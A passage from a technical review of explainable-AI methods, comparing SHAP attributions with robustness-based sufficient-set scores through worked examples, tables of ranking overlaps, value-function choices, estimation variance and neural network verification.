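The Shapley axioms do not require a feature's score to reflect whether the feature is relevant. The null player axiom gives zero to a player who adds nothing, but other players can also receive zero. In the two-feature model, x₁ adds 1/4 in one order and subtracts 1/4 in the other, so its score averages to zero.

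The axiom doesn't require a zero for x₂ either, because x₂ is not a null player in SHAP's game. When x₁ is unknown, learning that x₂ is 1 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4. Although x₂ is irrelevant to keeping the output at 1, SHAP counts this information because it averages over both orders in which the two features can be revealed.

According to Létoffé and colleagues, the reading of zero that the critics attack comes from Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 paper, in which a value of zero indicates that a feature makes no contribution. The examples show that this reading is unsafe, because a user who sees only a SHAP value of zero cannot tell whether the feature did nothing or had effects that cancelled out.

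The argument for giving irrelevant features a non-zero value is that SHAP explains how a prediction differs from the average. In the earlier example, the approved applicant has a guarantor and a default. Three quarters of all applicants are approved, so the gap to explain is 1/4, which is the sum of the guarantor's 3/8 and the default's −1/8. The default's value is negative because applicants with a default are approved less often in general. A loan officer might well say that the default counted against this applicant but the guarantor made up for it.

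The critics would answer that the default made no difference to this approval, because the applicant would have been approved with or without it. The default's score of −1/8 comes entirely from imagining the applicant without a guarantor. This is a good objection if the applicant wants to know whether to worry about losing the loan. It is weaker if the question is why an applicant with this record did better than average, because the average already includes people without guarantors.

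The sSHAP variant recodes each output as 1 or 0, which meets the critics' objection in the two-feature regression model but not in the lender's rule. In the regression model, recoding removes the cancellation between high and low outputs, so x₁ gets 1/2 and x₂ gets 0. The lender's rule already has a 0/1 output of this kind, and the default still gets −1/8 because SHAP averages over cases in which the guarantor is absent.

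Others defend SHAP by pointing to its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik, who acknowledge the criticisms but cite SHAP's "demonstrated effectiveness" and its part in discoveries in science, engineering and business. The critics reply that SHAP's popularity cannot show that it is rigorous, and that the most significant conclusions based on it should be reassessed. They also reject the suggestion that domain experts check SHAP's results, because such checks are error-prone for complex models.

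The argument is also about usefulness, so the reply about popularity doesn't fully answer it. A method can help a scientist choose which variable to study next without guaranteeing anything about a single prediction. But a list of successful applications is also weak evidence unless someone shows that the SHAP values led to the discoveries and that a simpler method would not have.

Some researchers work on SHAP without taking a side. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) present a way to compute exact SHAP values for neural networks. They acknowledge the critique and say they do not aim to defend SHAP's axiomatic foundations. Exact computation wouldn't answer the critique, because the critics' examples already use exact SHAP values.

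### What the 0/1 game leaves out

The opposite complaint is that a score based on sufficient sets discards information many users need, because in the 0/1 game the size of a possible change affects the score only through whether it exceeds the tolerance.

Suppose a model adds $100,000 to the price of a house for an extra bedroom and $1,000 for a new fence. Half of all houses have each feature, independently of the other, and the house being priced has both. SHAP attributes $50,000 to the bedroom and $500 to the fence. If any difference in price counts as a change, both features must stay fixed to keep the prediction the same, so the corrected SHAP scores are 1/2 each. If differences of up to $10,000 are tolerated, the bedroom scores 1 and the fence scores 0. No tolerance gives scores that reflect the bedroom adding a hundred times as much as the fence.

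The critics' two-feature example depends on the tolerance too, because x₂ is irrelevant only if 1 and 3/2 count as different outputs. If outputs within 1/2 of each other count as the same, the only change that counts is the fall to −1/2, which requires both features to become 0. Fixing either feature prevents this fall, so both are relevant, with corrected scores of 1/2 each. SHAP's values for this model don't depend on a tolerance.

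The corrected SHAP scores also lose the direction of a feature's effect. If the input to the linear model is changed to (0, 3, −1), the model's score is 0.5. SHAP gives b a value of 3 and c a value of −2, because b raises the score and c lowers it. If each feature can move by up to 1, any of them alone can turn the "yes" into a "no", and the corrected SHAP scores are 1/3 each. The 1/3 for c reflects only the need to stop c from falling further, so it doesn't show that c's present value already counts against the prediction.

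The critics deliberately ignore how far an output is from the prediction. One of their conditions, strong value independence, requires that the scores stay the same when we replace the model's outputs, as long as every output that differed from the prediction still differs from it. Replacing −1/2 with −1,000 in the two-feature model would therefore not change the corrected scores.

This condition makes good sense for class labels, which have no size or order. It is harder to accept for prices or estimated risks, where a user may care a great deal about how much a feature could change the output. AxFi and EVA retain some information about degree, but neither divides a quantity among the features as SHAP does.

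### How far the rankings differ on real data

*The Explanation Game – Rekindled* also compares the two rankings on trained models, using 50 predictions from each of ten tabular datasets and 20 from MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The critics recorded the samples that the SHAP tool drew and gave them to nuSHAP. They used SHAP's exact method for the four smallest datasets and its sampling methods for the rest.

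The researchers compared the rankings using rank-biased overlap, which finds the share of features that two lists have in common in their top one, top two, top three places and so on, and takes a weighted sum of these shares. They set the measure's "persistence" to 0.5, which halves the weight at each step, and stopped at the fifth place. They ranked the SHAP values both with their signs, so that large negative values came last, and by absolute value. Ranking by absolute value is the fairer comparison because corrected SHAP scores are never negative.

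They concluded that there was "essentially no correlation" between the two tools. One way to test this is to calculate how much unrelated rankings would overlap. On average, two random orderings of n features have a fraction d/n of their top d features in common. With the researchers' settings, the expected overlap is about 1.78/n, or 0.41 for the four features of iris. The last column of the table shows this expected overlap next to the mean overlaps the researchers found.

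| Dataset | Model | Features | Mean overlap, signed | Mean overlap, by size | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | Decision tree | 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| corral | Logistic regression | 6 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| mux6 | Decision tree | 6 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| adult | Logistic regression | 14 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| connect-4 | Nearest neighbours | 42 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
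| spectf | Nearest neighbours | 44 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| spambase | Nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| coil2000 | Boosted trees | 85 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| clean1 | Boosted trees | 166 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| dna | Boosted trees | 180 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | Neural network | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On all ten tabular datasets, the mean overlap is higher than chance would produce, and on iris it is close to the maximum. "Essentially no correlation" describes MNIST but not the table as a whole. The rankings usually have something in common but often differ in their leading features. The overlap also varies widely between individual predictions. On adult, a set of census records, the overlap by size ranges from 0.05 to 0.88.

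The researchers were also surprised that the overlap was never 1. Their settings probably explain this. If the sum stops at the fifth place, two identical rankings score only 0.97, or 0.94 when there are four features. The highest overlaps they report are 0.97 on corral and mux6 and 0.94 on iris, so some rankings they count as different may have been identical.

The zero for MNIST is hard to interpret. Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, but the measure counts picking one pixel instead of its neighbour as a complete mismatch. nuSHAP also tested sufficiency on an average of only about 2,930 sampled images, which is very few for ruling out counterexamples among 784 pixels.

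Corral and mux6 provide a cleaner test because each has six binary features and so only 64 possible inputs. nuSHAP used an average of 63.7 samples on corral and 63.9 on mux6, so its sufficiency tests covered nearly the whole input space, and SHAP used its exact method. The mean overlaps by size were 0.50 for corral and 0.69 for mux6, well above chance but well below the maximum of 0.97. This is good evidence that the two definitions produce different rankings on trained models even when poor sampling is not the cause.

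A difference between the two rankings is not evidence that SHAP's is wrong. The researchers who made the comparison also proposed the alternative, and they use its ranking as the standard. When the two tools agree on most of the top features but order them differently, *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* says that SHAP computed the order incorrectly. By the same reasoning, one could take SHAP as the standard and find nuSHAP at fault. Robustness-based scores can also disagree this much with one another, as AxFi and WFFA did in Huang and colleagues' comparison, although both give irrelevant inputs a score of zero.

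## Which altered inputs should count

SHAP values and sufficient sets both depend on how the model responds to altered versions of the original input. For both measures, the choice of alterations can determine whether a feature appears to matter at all.

### Four ways to fill in an absent feature

SHAP has to fill in the features outside a coalition S, and the four main value functions take the missing values from different places:

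$$\begin{aligned}
\text{baseline:}\quad & v(S)=f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S})\\
\text{marginal:}\quad & v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\bigr]\\
\text{conditional:}\quad & v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]\\
\text{causal:}\quad & v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]
\end{aligned}$$

Here x_S contains the actual values of the features in S, S̄ is the set of absent features, and X is an input drawn at random from the population.

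The baseline version takes every missing value from one reference input, b, such as the average applicant. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that b can be chosen so that the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. If a lender picks a reference applicant of the same age as the real one, age stays fixed and receives no attribution.

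The marginal version of SHAP draws the missing values from the background data regardless of the values held fixed, so it may combine a 19-year-old applicant with someone else's 30-year credit history. The conditional version uses only values that are plausible given the fixed ones, so a 19-year-old gets a short credit history.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues introduced the causal version in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020). Judea Pearl's symbol *do* means setting a variable from outside instead of observing it. Observing a warm day makes it more likely that the season is summer, but heating a town does not change the season. The causal version therefore adjusts the absent features only if the fixed ones affect them.

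Sarpong and Commey note that the marginal and conditional versions agree only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, but it is hard to compute, so they approximated it with the marginal one. The software may therefore compute a different quantity from the one they defined in 2017.

A model with a duplicated feature shows how much the choice of altered inputs matters. The model, f = 10x₁, ignores a second feature, x₂, which always equals x₁. Both features average 0 and equal 1 in the input being explained, so SHAP has to divide a difference of 10 between this prediction and the average one.

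| Value function | v(x₁ alone) | v(x₂ alone) | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with b = (0, 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Marginal | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Conditional | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Causal, if x₁ causes x₂ | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Causal, if x₂ causes x₁ | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Causal, if something else causes both | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

All six rows assign 0 to the empty coalition and 10 to the full one. They differ only in whether knowing x₂ gives any information about x₁. In the conditional version it does, because x₁ and x₂ are always equal. In the causal version it does only if x₂ causes x₁, which data on x₁ and x₂ alone can't establish.

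Heskes and colleagues also discuss an asymmetric variant, which averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If x₂ causes x₁, then x₂ always comes first and receives all 10 points, although the model never reads it.

### True to the model or true to the data

Sundararajan and Najmi object to the conditional version because it could mislead an audit. Suppose a rule forbids a model from using a certain feature, and the model doesn't use it. If that feature is correlated with one the model does use, conditional SHAP may still give it a large value, and the auditor may conclude that the model broke the rule. They found the same effect in a linear model of disease progression, built from data on 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of its ten features, but conditional SHAP gave non-zero values to the other seven, while the baseline version gave them zero.

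They also found that conditional SHAP can fail on ordinary data. Measurements such as blood pressure may never repeat if they are recorded precisely enough. If all of a patient's values are unique, fixing any single feature leaves that patient as the only match in the data. The first feature in each order then gets the whole gap between the patient's prediction and the average prediction, and averaging over orders gives every feature an equal share, whatever the model does. Treating nearby values as equal avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how close values must be to count as equal.

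Sundararajan and Najmi give a uniqueness theorem for the baseline version whose conditions apply to the model rather than to the game. One condition is that changing units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not change the attributions. They also correct the 2017 theorem. Local accuracy, missingness and consistency do not uniquely determine the Shapley values without symmetry, because giving each feature its marginal contribution in one fixed order also satisfies all three.

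Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, prefer the marginal version for a causal reason. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the model. A rise in someone's income may change their debt, but typing a higher income into a form leaves the debt field as it was, and only the typed numbers cause the model's output. The way to learn what a field does is therefore to set it and let the other fields vary as they normally do. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation corrected an error in their definition, and researchers who tried to estimate the conditional version more accurately were making SHAP worse.

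Heskes and colleagues accept that marginal SHAP explains the algorithm, but argue that people usually want an explanation that refers to the world. They describe a model of bicycle rentals that takes season and temperature as inputs but in effect uses only temperature. Marginal SHAP gives the same explanation for two days at 13 degrees, one in autumn and one in winter. A person would probably say that the winter day was unusually warm and the autumn day was cool. Marginal SHAP also assigns no importance to root causes that affect the prediction only through other features, such as a genetic marker that raises a measured risk factor.

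The conditional version also has a practical defence. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) observes that spreading credit over correlated features can reveal hidden dependencies. Suppose a lender's model uses postcode but not ethnicity, and the two are closely linked. Marginal SHAP gives ethnicity zero credit. This is correct about the model's formula but could falsely reassure an auditor worried about the model's effects.

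*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) describes a common compromise, which is to use the marginal version to be "true to the model" and the conditional version to be "true to the data". The auditor in this example needs both, since the marginal version shows whether the model uses the field and the conditional version shows whether different fields carry the same information. But the advice doesn't help someone who has only one chart of SHAP values and no note of which version produced it.

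*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* considers the marginal and conditional versions more practical than the causal one. In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to all three. They argue that the marginal version omits indirect effects, that the conditional version reverses causation when it infers a cause from its effect, and that the causal version can force an effect to a value it might not have reached without its cause. Their alternative treats each arrow in a causal diagram as a player. They show that it is the only method with four properties they consider essential, but it still requires a correct diagram.

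### Inputs that never occur

In the duplicate-feature example, marginal SHAP evaluates the model at points such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, which never occur in the data. Its values for f are still sensible because f doesn't use x₂. The model g = 10x₁ + 1,000(x₁ − x₂) makes the same predictions as f on every real input, because the two features are always equal there and the second term is zero. But marginal SHAP gives x₁ a value of 1,010 and x₂ a value of −1,000 for g. Conditional SHAP gives each feature a value of 5 for both models.

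A model is trained on real cases, which may do little or nothing to constrain its outputs on unrealistic inputs. Marginal SHAP can depend on these outputs, even though nobody may have chosen or checked them. Anyone who can alter them can also manipulate the model's SHAP values without changing its predictions on real inputs.

Versions of SHAP that draw missing values from data can differ in how many unrealistic combinations of values they create. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues distinguish between taking all the missing values from the same row and drawing each one separately. Drawing them separately also breaks the links among the missing features. This can change the model's average output, and with it the total that SHAP divides among the features. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that multiplies two features, which are both 0 half the time and both 1 otherwise. The average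 output is 1/2 if the two values come from the same row and 1/4 if they are drawn separately.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved upper limits on how much a coalition's value can change under each version when the model or the input changes. Limits on the change in SHAP values follow from these. When one model replaces another, the limit for the conditional version is the largest difference between the two models on realistic inputs. For the baseline and marginal versions, it is the largest difference on any input. The conditional version is therefore steadier in this respect, and its limit is zero for f and g because they never differ on realistic inputs.

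The order reverses when the input changes. If the model's output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs, the same limit applies to the baseline and marginal versions. For the conditional version, the multiplier is L + 2BM, where B is the largest absolute value of the output and M measures how quickly the likely values of the absent features shift as the fixed ones change. For two normally distributed features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a model with outputs between 0 and 1, Lin and colleagues' formula adds nothing to L if the features are independent, about 3 at a correlation of 0.9, and about 10 at 0.99. These are worst-case figures, so the actual changes may be much smaller. They also assume exact calculation, but estimates of the conditional version are more prone to error.

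Whether f and g should have the same explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Lin and colleagues suggest that equal attributions may be reasonable for models that agree on all realistic inputs. But if x₁ and x₂ are readings from two sensors, an engineer would want to know that g produces wild outputs as soon as one sensor drifts.

### The size and shape of the perturbation region

For sufficient sets, the corresponding choice is the perturbation region. Which sets are sufficient can depend heavily on the region's size. For example, the linear classifier from the previous section computes 4a + b + 2c − 0.5, so the input (0, 3, 1) scores 4.5 and is classified as "yes". The score has to fall to zero for the prediction to change.

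| Each feature can move by up to | Minimal sufficient sets | Corrected SHAP scores of a, b and c |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.64 | The empty set | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.7 | {a}, {b} and {c} | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 0.8 | {a} and {c} | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| 1 | {a} and {b, c} | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 1.25 | {a} | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | {a, b} and {a, c} | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 3 | {a, c} | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| 4.5 or more | {a, b, c} | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

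When ε is below 0.64, the largest possible fall is 7 times ε, which is not enough to reach zero. When ε is 4.5 or more, every feature can change the prediction alone. As ε increases between these values, feature b becomes relevant and then irrelevant three times before staying relevant. The critics of SHAP require every irrelevant feature to score zero, but here whether b should score zero depends on the choice of ε.

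If altered inputs can come from the whole input space, the investigator doesn't have to choose a distance, but the answer can be uninformative. For a linear classifier whose features have no limits, every feature it uses must stay fixed to guarantee the same prediction. In practice, features do have limits, but setting them is another way of choosing which altered inputs count.

The shape of the region matters as well as its size, and it depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change to several features. The table uses the maximum norm, which limits the change in each feature separately. The Manhattan distance, one of several that Létoffé and colleagues list, limits the sum of the changes instead. If the changes can total at most 2 and a is fixed, the score falls most when the whole change is in c, and then it falls by only 4. So {a} is sufficient, whereas under the maximum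 norm either b or c must be fixed too. The Hamming distance limits how many features change but not by how much. Any one feature could then change enough to alter the prediction, so all three must stay fixed.

A separate limit on the change to each feature suits measurement errors, which can occur in every instrument at once, while a limit on the total change suits an attacker with a fixed budget. Both limits depend on the features' units, as does the ranking by smallest change.

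### Impossible inputs inside a guarantee

A perturbation region can contain impossible inputs too, and a single one can make a set of fixed features insufficient. Suppose an insurer's model offers cover to anyone who is at least 25 and has held a driving licence for at least two years. A customer is 45 and has held a licence for 25 years. If every combination of values counts, both features must stay fixed to guarantee the prediction. But if nobody can obtain a licence before the age of 17, anyone who has held one for 25 years is at least 42. If we exclude the impossible combinations, the licence alone is sufficient, and age is irrelevant even though the model uses it.

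Such a constraint shrinks the region, so smaller sets may become sufficient and the explanation can be easier to read. The duality between sufficient and contrastive sets still holds, because it does not depend on the region's shape.

Constraints can also make a feature relevant even though the model ignores it. Suppose a classifier outputs "high" when 10x₁ is above 5, and x₂ again always equals x₁. {x₁} is the only minimal sufficient set if all combinations count. If only possible inputs count, fixing x₂ also fixes x₁, so {x₂} is sufficient as well, and the corrected SHAP scores of x₁ and x₂ change from 1 and 0 to 1/2 each. Marginal and conditional SHAP disagree in the same way, but here the disagreement arises without any averaging.

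The guarantee holds only for inputs that satisfy the constraint. If x₁ and x₂ come from two sensors, the constrained explanation implies that protecting the second sensor is enough, but an attacker who tampers with the first breaks the link between them and changes the output. A typing error can also break a constraint, for example by producing a record of a 15-year-old who has held a licence for 25 years. Impossible inputs should therefore count when the concern is attack or malfunction, but they are a distraction when an ordinary customer wants to know why the model made its decision.

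### Sufficient sets over a data sample

Another way to keep to realistic inputs is to use a data sample as the region, as nuSHAP does when a verifier would be too slow. The result is then guaranteed only for the rows in the sample. Any counterexample the test finds is real, so a set that is sufficient over the whole input space always passes. A set that is too small can also pass if the sample contains no counterexample to it.

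In the extreme case, no other row shares any value with the original input, so fixing any single feature leaves only the input itself. Every feature then appears sufficient alone, and each of n features gets a corrected SHAP score of 1/n. Conditional SHAP produces the same equal split on such data for the same reason.

A sample can support a weaker guarantee. Suppose 300 randomly drawn customers match this one on the chosen features, and all 300 get the same prediction as this one. We can say with 95% confidence that the prediction differs for at most about 1% of such customers. The investigator has to choose the features before looking at these 300 cases, since a search through many sets of features will find some that pass by luck. Like other probabilistic explanations, this one depends on the population the customers are drawn from, and it doesn't protect against an attacker who looks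 for the exceptions.

### What shared inputs would settle

Disagreements about duplicated or correlated features would largely disappear if both measures used the same altered inputs. Marginal SHAP and the corrected score both give the unused x₂ no credit when all combinations are allowed, and conditional SHAP and the corrected score both split the credit equally when only possible inputs are allowed. Comparing marginal SHAP with a constrained sufficient set would show a conflict over x₂, but it would come from using different altered inputs, not from the difference between an average and a guarantee.

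The reversed ranking in the linear classifier also depends on which altered inputs count. SHAP put b first and a last because it compared the input with a population in which every feature averages 0. If SHAP instead averages evenly over the region in which each feature moves by up to 1, the average score is 4.5, the same as the actual score, so every SHAP value is zero. This removes the conflict, but only because there is no difference between the two scores for SHAP to divide among the features.

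Applying SHAP to the decision, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, brings the two methods' results closer. Within this region, the chance of a "no" is 4.0% with nothing fixed, 3.5% with b fixed, 0.8% with c fixed and zero with a fixed. Fixing any two features also brings it to zero. SHAP then attributes about 51% of the gap to a, 8% to b and 41% to c. The corrected scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so both methods now rank a first. The corrected score still gives b and c equal credit because fixing either one alone doesn't guarantee a "yes", while SHAP gives c about five times as much credit as b because fixing c removes most of the chance of a "no".

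SHAP scores depend on how common each input is, even when the set of inputs stays the same. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a model that adds two independent features, each either 1 or 2. If the first is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 10%, then for an input with both at 2, SHAP gives the first 0.1 and the second 0.9. They regard this as a failure of symmetry, since the two features have the same value and the same role in the model. Janzing and colleagues reply that the rarer value accounts for more of the departure from the average. If any change in the sum counts as a change in the prediction, the corrected scores are 1/2 each, whatever the frequencies.

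Switching between marginal and conditional SHAP would not remove the critics' examples of misleading values either. The two versions coincide in those examples, which assume that features are independent and all inputs are equally likely. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* also argues that baselines are inadequate. In the critics' two-feature regression model, a baseline of (0, 0) gives the relevant feature a value of 1/2 and the irrelevant feature a value of 1. In the paper's experiments, the two tools also ranked features differently, even though they used the same samples.

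Even with agreement on which altered inputs should count, SHAP would still not measure how sensitive a model is to each feature. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* considers a model that multiplies independent features, each with mean 0. The average output is 0 whenever any feature is absent, so the features always receive equal shares. With two features, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 100, the output is 100 and each feature has a SHAP value of 50. Raising x₁ by 1 would double the output to 200, while raising x₂ by 1 would increase it only to 101.

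## What can be computed and with what guarantee

Most of the examples so far had only a few features, so we could work out the value of every coalition by hand. With more features, this soon becomes impossible. Checking whether a set of features is sufficient is also hard, but it requires a different kind of computation, so the two methods offer different guarantees.

### Why exact SHAP values are hard to compute

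A model with n features has 2ⁿ coalitions. If SHAP draws the absent values from 100 background rows, each coalition takes 100 runs of the model. Explaining one prediction with 20 features then takes about 105 million runs, and with 30 features about 107 billion.

Complexity theory makes a general faster method very unlikely, though these figures alone don't rule one out. Problems in the class NP involve deciding whether a solution exists, such as an input that makes a logical formula true, while problems in #P ("sharp P") involve counting the solutions. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P.

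Computing SHAP values can be at least as hard as counting the inputs for which a classifier outputs 1, because the count can be calculated from the SHAP values. Suppose a classifier outputs 0 or 1 and has ten features, each also 0 or 1, with all inputs equally likely. By the efficiency property, the SHAP values for an input with output 1 add up to 1 minus the average output. If they add up to 0.75, the average output is 0.25, so exactly 256 of the 1,024 inputs have the output 1.

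With a small background sample, the average is easy to compute, so this argument no longer applies directly. But each SHAP value is still a weighted sum over a huge number of coalitions, and Boetius and colleagues cite proofs that computing it exactly for neural networks is #P-hard in general. They add that this is a worst-case result, so particular networks may be much easier.

### Models with a shortcut

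Under marginal SHAP, a feature in an additive model adds the same amount to every coalition it joins, so one calculation is enough to find its SHAP value. Linear models are the simplest case.

Decision trees allow a different shortcut, which TreeSHAP uses. A tree sends each input through a series of tests to a leaf, and the leaf holds the output. Suppose the absent features take their values from one background row. To find out which coalitions reach a given leaf, we need to look only at the features tested on the way to it:

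- If the applicant's value passes and the row's value fails, the feature must be in the coalition.
- If the row's value passes and the applicant's value fails, the feature must be out of the coalition.
- If both values pass, the feature makes no difference.
- If both values fail, no coalition reaches the leaf.

For example, a leaf with an output of 60 might require income to be in the coalition and debt to be out. If income joins first, it adds 60, and debt then takes the 60 away. If debt joins first, no coalition in that order reaches the leaf. On average, income gets +30 and debt gets −30. In general, when a features must be in and b must be out, a leaf with output c gives these amounts:

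$$\frac{c\,(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\ \text{ to each feature that must be in,}\qquad -\frac{c\,a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\ \text{ to each that must be out}$$

By additivity, TreeSHAP sums these amounts over the leaves and trees, then averages over the background rows. The result is exact, and the computation grows with the number of leaves and rows instead of the number of coalitions. An older version of TreeSHAP replaces the background rows with the number of training cases that went down each branch, which gives a different value function.

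### Estimates from a sample of coalitions

Neural networks have no such structure in general, so users normally estimate their SHAP values. KernelSHAP does this by turning the Shapley formula into a regression. It looks for attributions that, added up within each coalition, come as close as possible to that coalition's value:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{\varnothing\neq S\neq N}\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}\Bigl[v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i=v(N)-v(\varnothing)$$

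With these weights, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. In the lender's example from the section on fair division, income alone raised the score by 20, debt alone raised it by 10, and the two together raised it by 50. No pair of attributions can match all three increases. The regression requires the attributions to sum to 50, and since the two single-feature coalitions have equal weight, it splits the remaining 20 points evenly. Income gets 30 and debt gets 20, as before.

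The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With ten features, a coalition of one feature has a weight of 0.1, while a coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014. KernelSHAP saves time by solving the regression on a sample of coalitions, and it picks those with large weights more often.

LeverageSHAP, which Christopher Musco and Teal Witter proposed in 2025, solves the same regression with a different sample. A leverage score measures how much one data point can influence the result of a regression. Here each data point is a coalition, and its score is 1 divided by the number of coalitions of that size. LeverageSHAP samples in proportion to these scores, so it picks a size uniformly at random and then a random coalition of that size. It picks medium-sized coalitions more often than KernelSHAP does. Musco and Witter prove that a sample whose size grows only slightly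 faster than the number of features gives, with high probability, nearly as good a fit as the full regression.

TreeMSR, also from 2025, fits a set of decision trees to the sampled coalition values, with the presence or absence of each feature as the inputs. It computes the trees' Shapley values exactly, then uses sampling to estimate the Shapley values of the trees' errors. By additivity, the two parts sum to an estimate for the original game. If the trees fit well, the errors left to estimate by sampling are small.

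### How much explanations vary between runs

Running SHAP twice on the same model and input can give different explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a refused applicant in a German credit dataset. In one run, the top three features were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the state of the checking account and credit history.

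The study covered four tabular datasets with 8 to 16 features and five kinds of model. The researchers explained each prediction five times, drawing a new sample of 100 background rows each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs. They counted two runs as disagreeing when the overlap between their top three features fell below a threshold derived from randomly perturbed rankings. For a transformer adapted to tabular data, 24% of pairs disagreed on census incomes, 28% on the German credit data, 30% on diabetes cases and 49% on Give Me Some Credit, a larger lending dataset.

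On this last dataset, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of pairs. The attributions had moved very little, and almost no pair exceeded the threshold on a standard measure of distance. When several features have similar attributions, small shifts can reorder them. Such reordering also occurred for predictions in which the model was highly confident.

Skipped coalitions can explain the variation between KernelSHAP runs on only one of the datasets. The researchers allowed up to 1,024 coalitions, and a table with ten features or fewer has no more than that. On the three datasets with eight or ten features, the variation should therefore come almost entirely from the background rows. Each new sample of rows changes the value function, so the five runs estimate slightly different quantities, and an exact method given the same five samples would also produce different rankings.

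One remedy is to summarise the background data as a few cluster averages, which hardly change from run to run. But Hwang and colleagues found that the resulting stable explanations can differ from those based on all the background data. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, explanations from cluster averages disagreed with the full-background explanation in 89% of comparisons, versus 6% for explanations from random rows. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the results of several runs, but one run over 9,000 test cases took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor (GPU). Their thresholds depend on assumptions about random rankings, and the percentages measure how often rankings change, not harm to applicants.

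### How a verifier bounds a network's output

A verifier has to cover infinitely many inputs, so it cannot test them one at a time. The simplest alternative is interval bound propagation, which passes a range of inputs through the network at once.

A small example network has two inputs and one layer of two ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave others unchanged. The units compute h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), and the network predicts "yes" if the margin h₂ − h₁ + 0.5 is positive. At the input (2, 1), the margin is 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. If each input can move by up to 1, x₁ ranges from 1 to 3 and x₂ from 0 to 2.

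| Quantity | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | 1 − 2 = −1 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| h₁ | 0 | 3 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| h₂ | 1 | 5 |
| Margin | 1 − 3 + 0.5 = −1.5 | 5 − 0 + 0.5 = 5.5 |

The method computes a lower bound on a difference by taking the lowest value of the part it adds and the highest value of the part it subtracts. The true margin can't be lower than this bound, but it may never get that low. Here the lower bound of −1.5 combines h₂ = 1, which requires x₁ = 1, with h₁ = 3, which requires x₁ = 3. No input satisfies both, so the negative bound doesn't show whether the true margin can be negative.

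The verifier can settle the question by splitting the problem into two cases at the unit whose behaviour is uncertain. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₁ is x₁ − x₂, and the margin simplifies to 2x₂ + 0.5, which is at least 0.5. If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₁ is 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂ + 0.5, which is at least 1.5. Both cases give "yes", so no permitted change can alter the prediction. Linear bound propagation, a more precise variant of the interval method, is based on simplifying the formula before computing its bounds.

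Bounding and splitting in this way is called branch and bound. A network with k uncertain units may need up to 2ᵏ cases, so the method can still be impractical for large networks. Meanwhile, the verifier searches for an input that changes the prediction, because it can stop as soon as it finds one.

### Why SHAP needs more from a verifier

This machinery is well suited to testing sufficiency, because the result depends only on whether the margin can fall to zero within the perturbation region. Any positive lower bound on the margin, whether 0.5 or 0.001, proves that the prediction holds throughout the region, and one counterexample proves that the prediction can change.

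SHAP values are harder to compute with a guarantee because their exact size matters. Every coalition, or subset of the features, contributes to the sum, and the value of each coalition is an average over background data. An interval from −1.5 to 5.5 may be good enough for a proof about one class, after some splitting, but it would be too wide to be useful as a feature's contribution.

Boetius and colleagues' method, VeriSHAP, avoids this by bounding many coalitions together. It gives each feature a switch, set to 1 for the actual value and 0 for the background value, and writes the value function as a network whose inputs are these switches. A branch is a group of coalitions that all include certain features and exclude certain others, with the remaining switches undecided. VeriSHAP lets the undecided switches take any value from 0 to 1, so it can use ordinary bound propagation on the whole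 branch.

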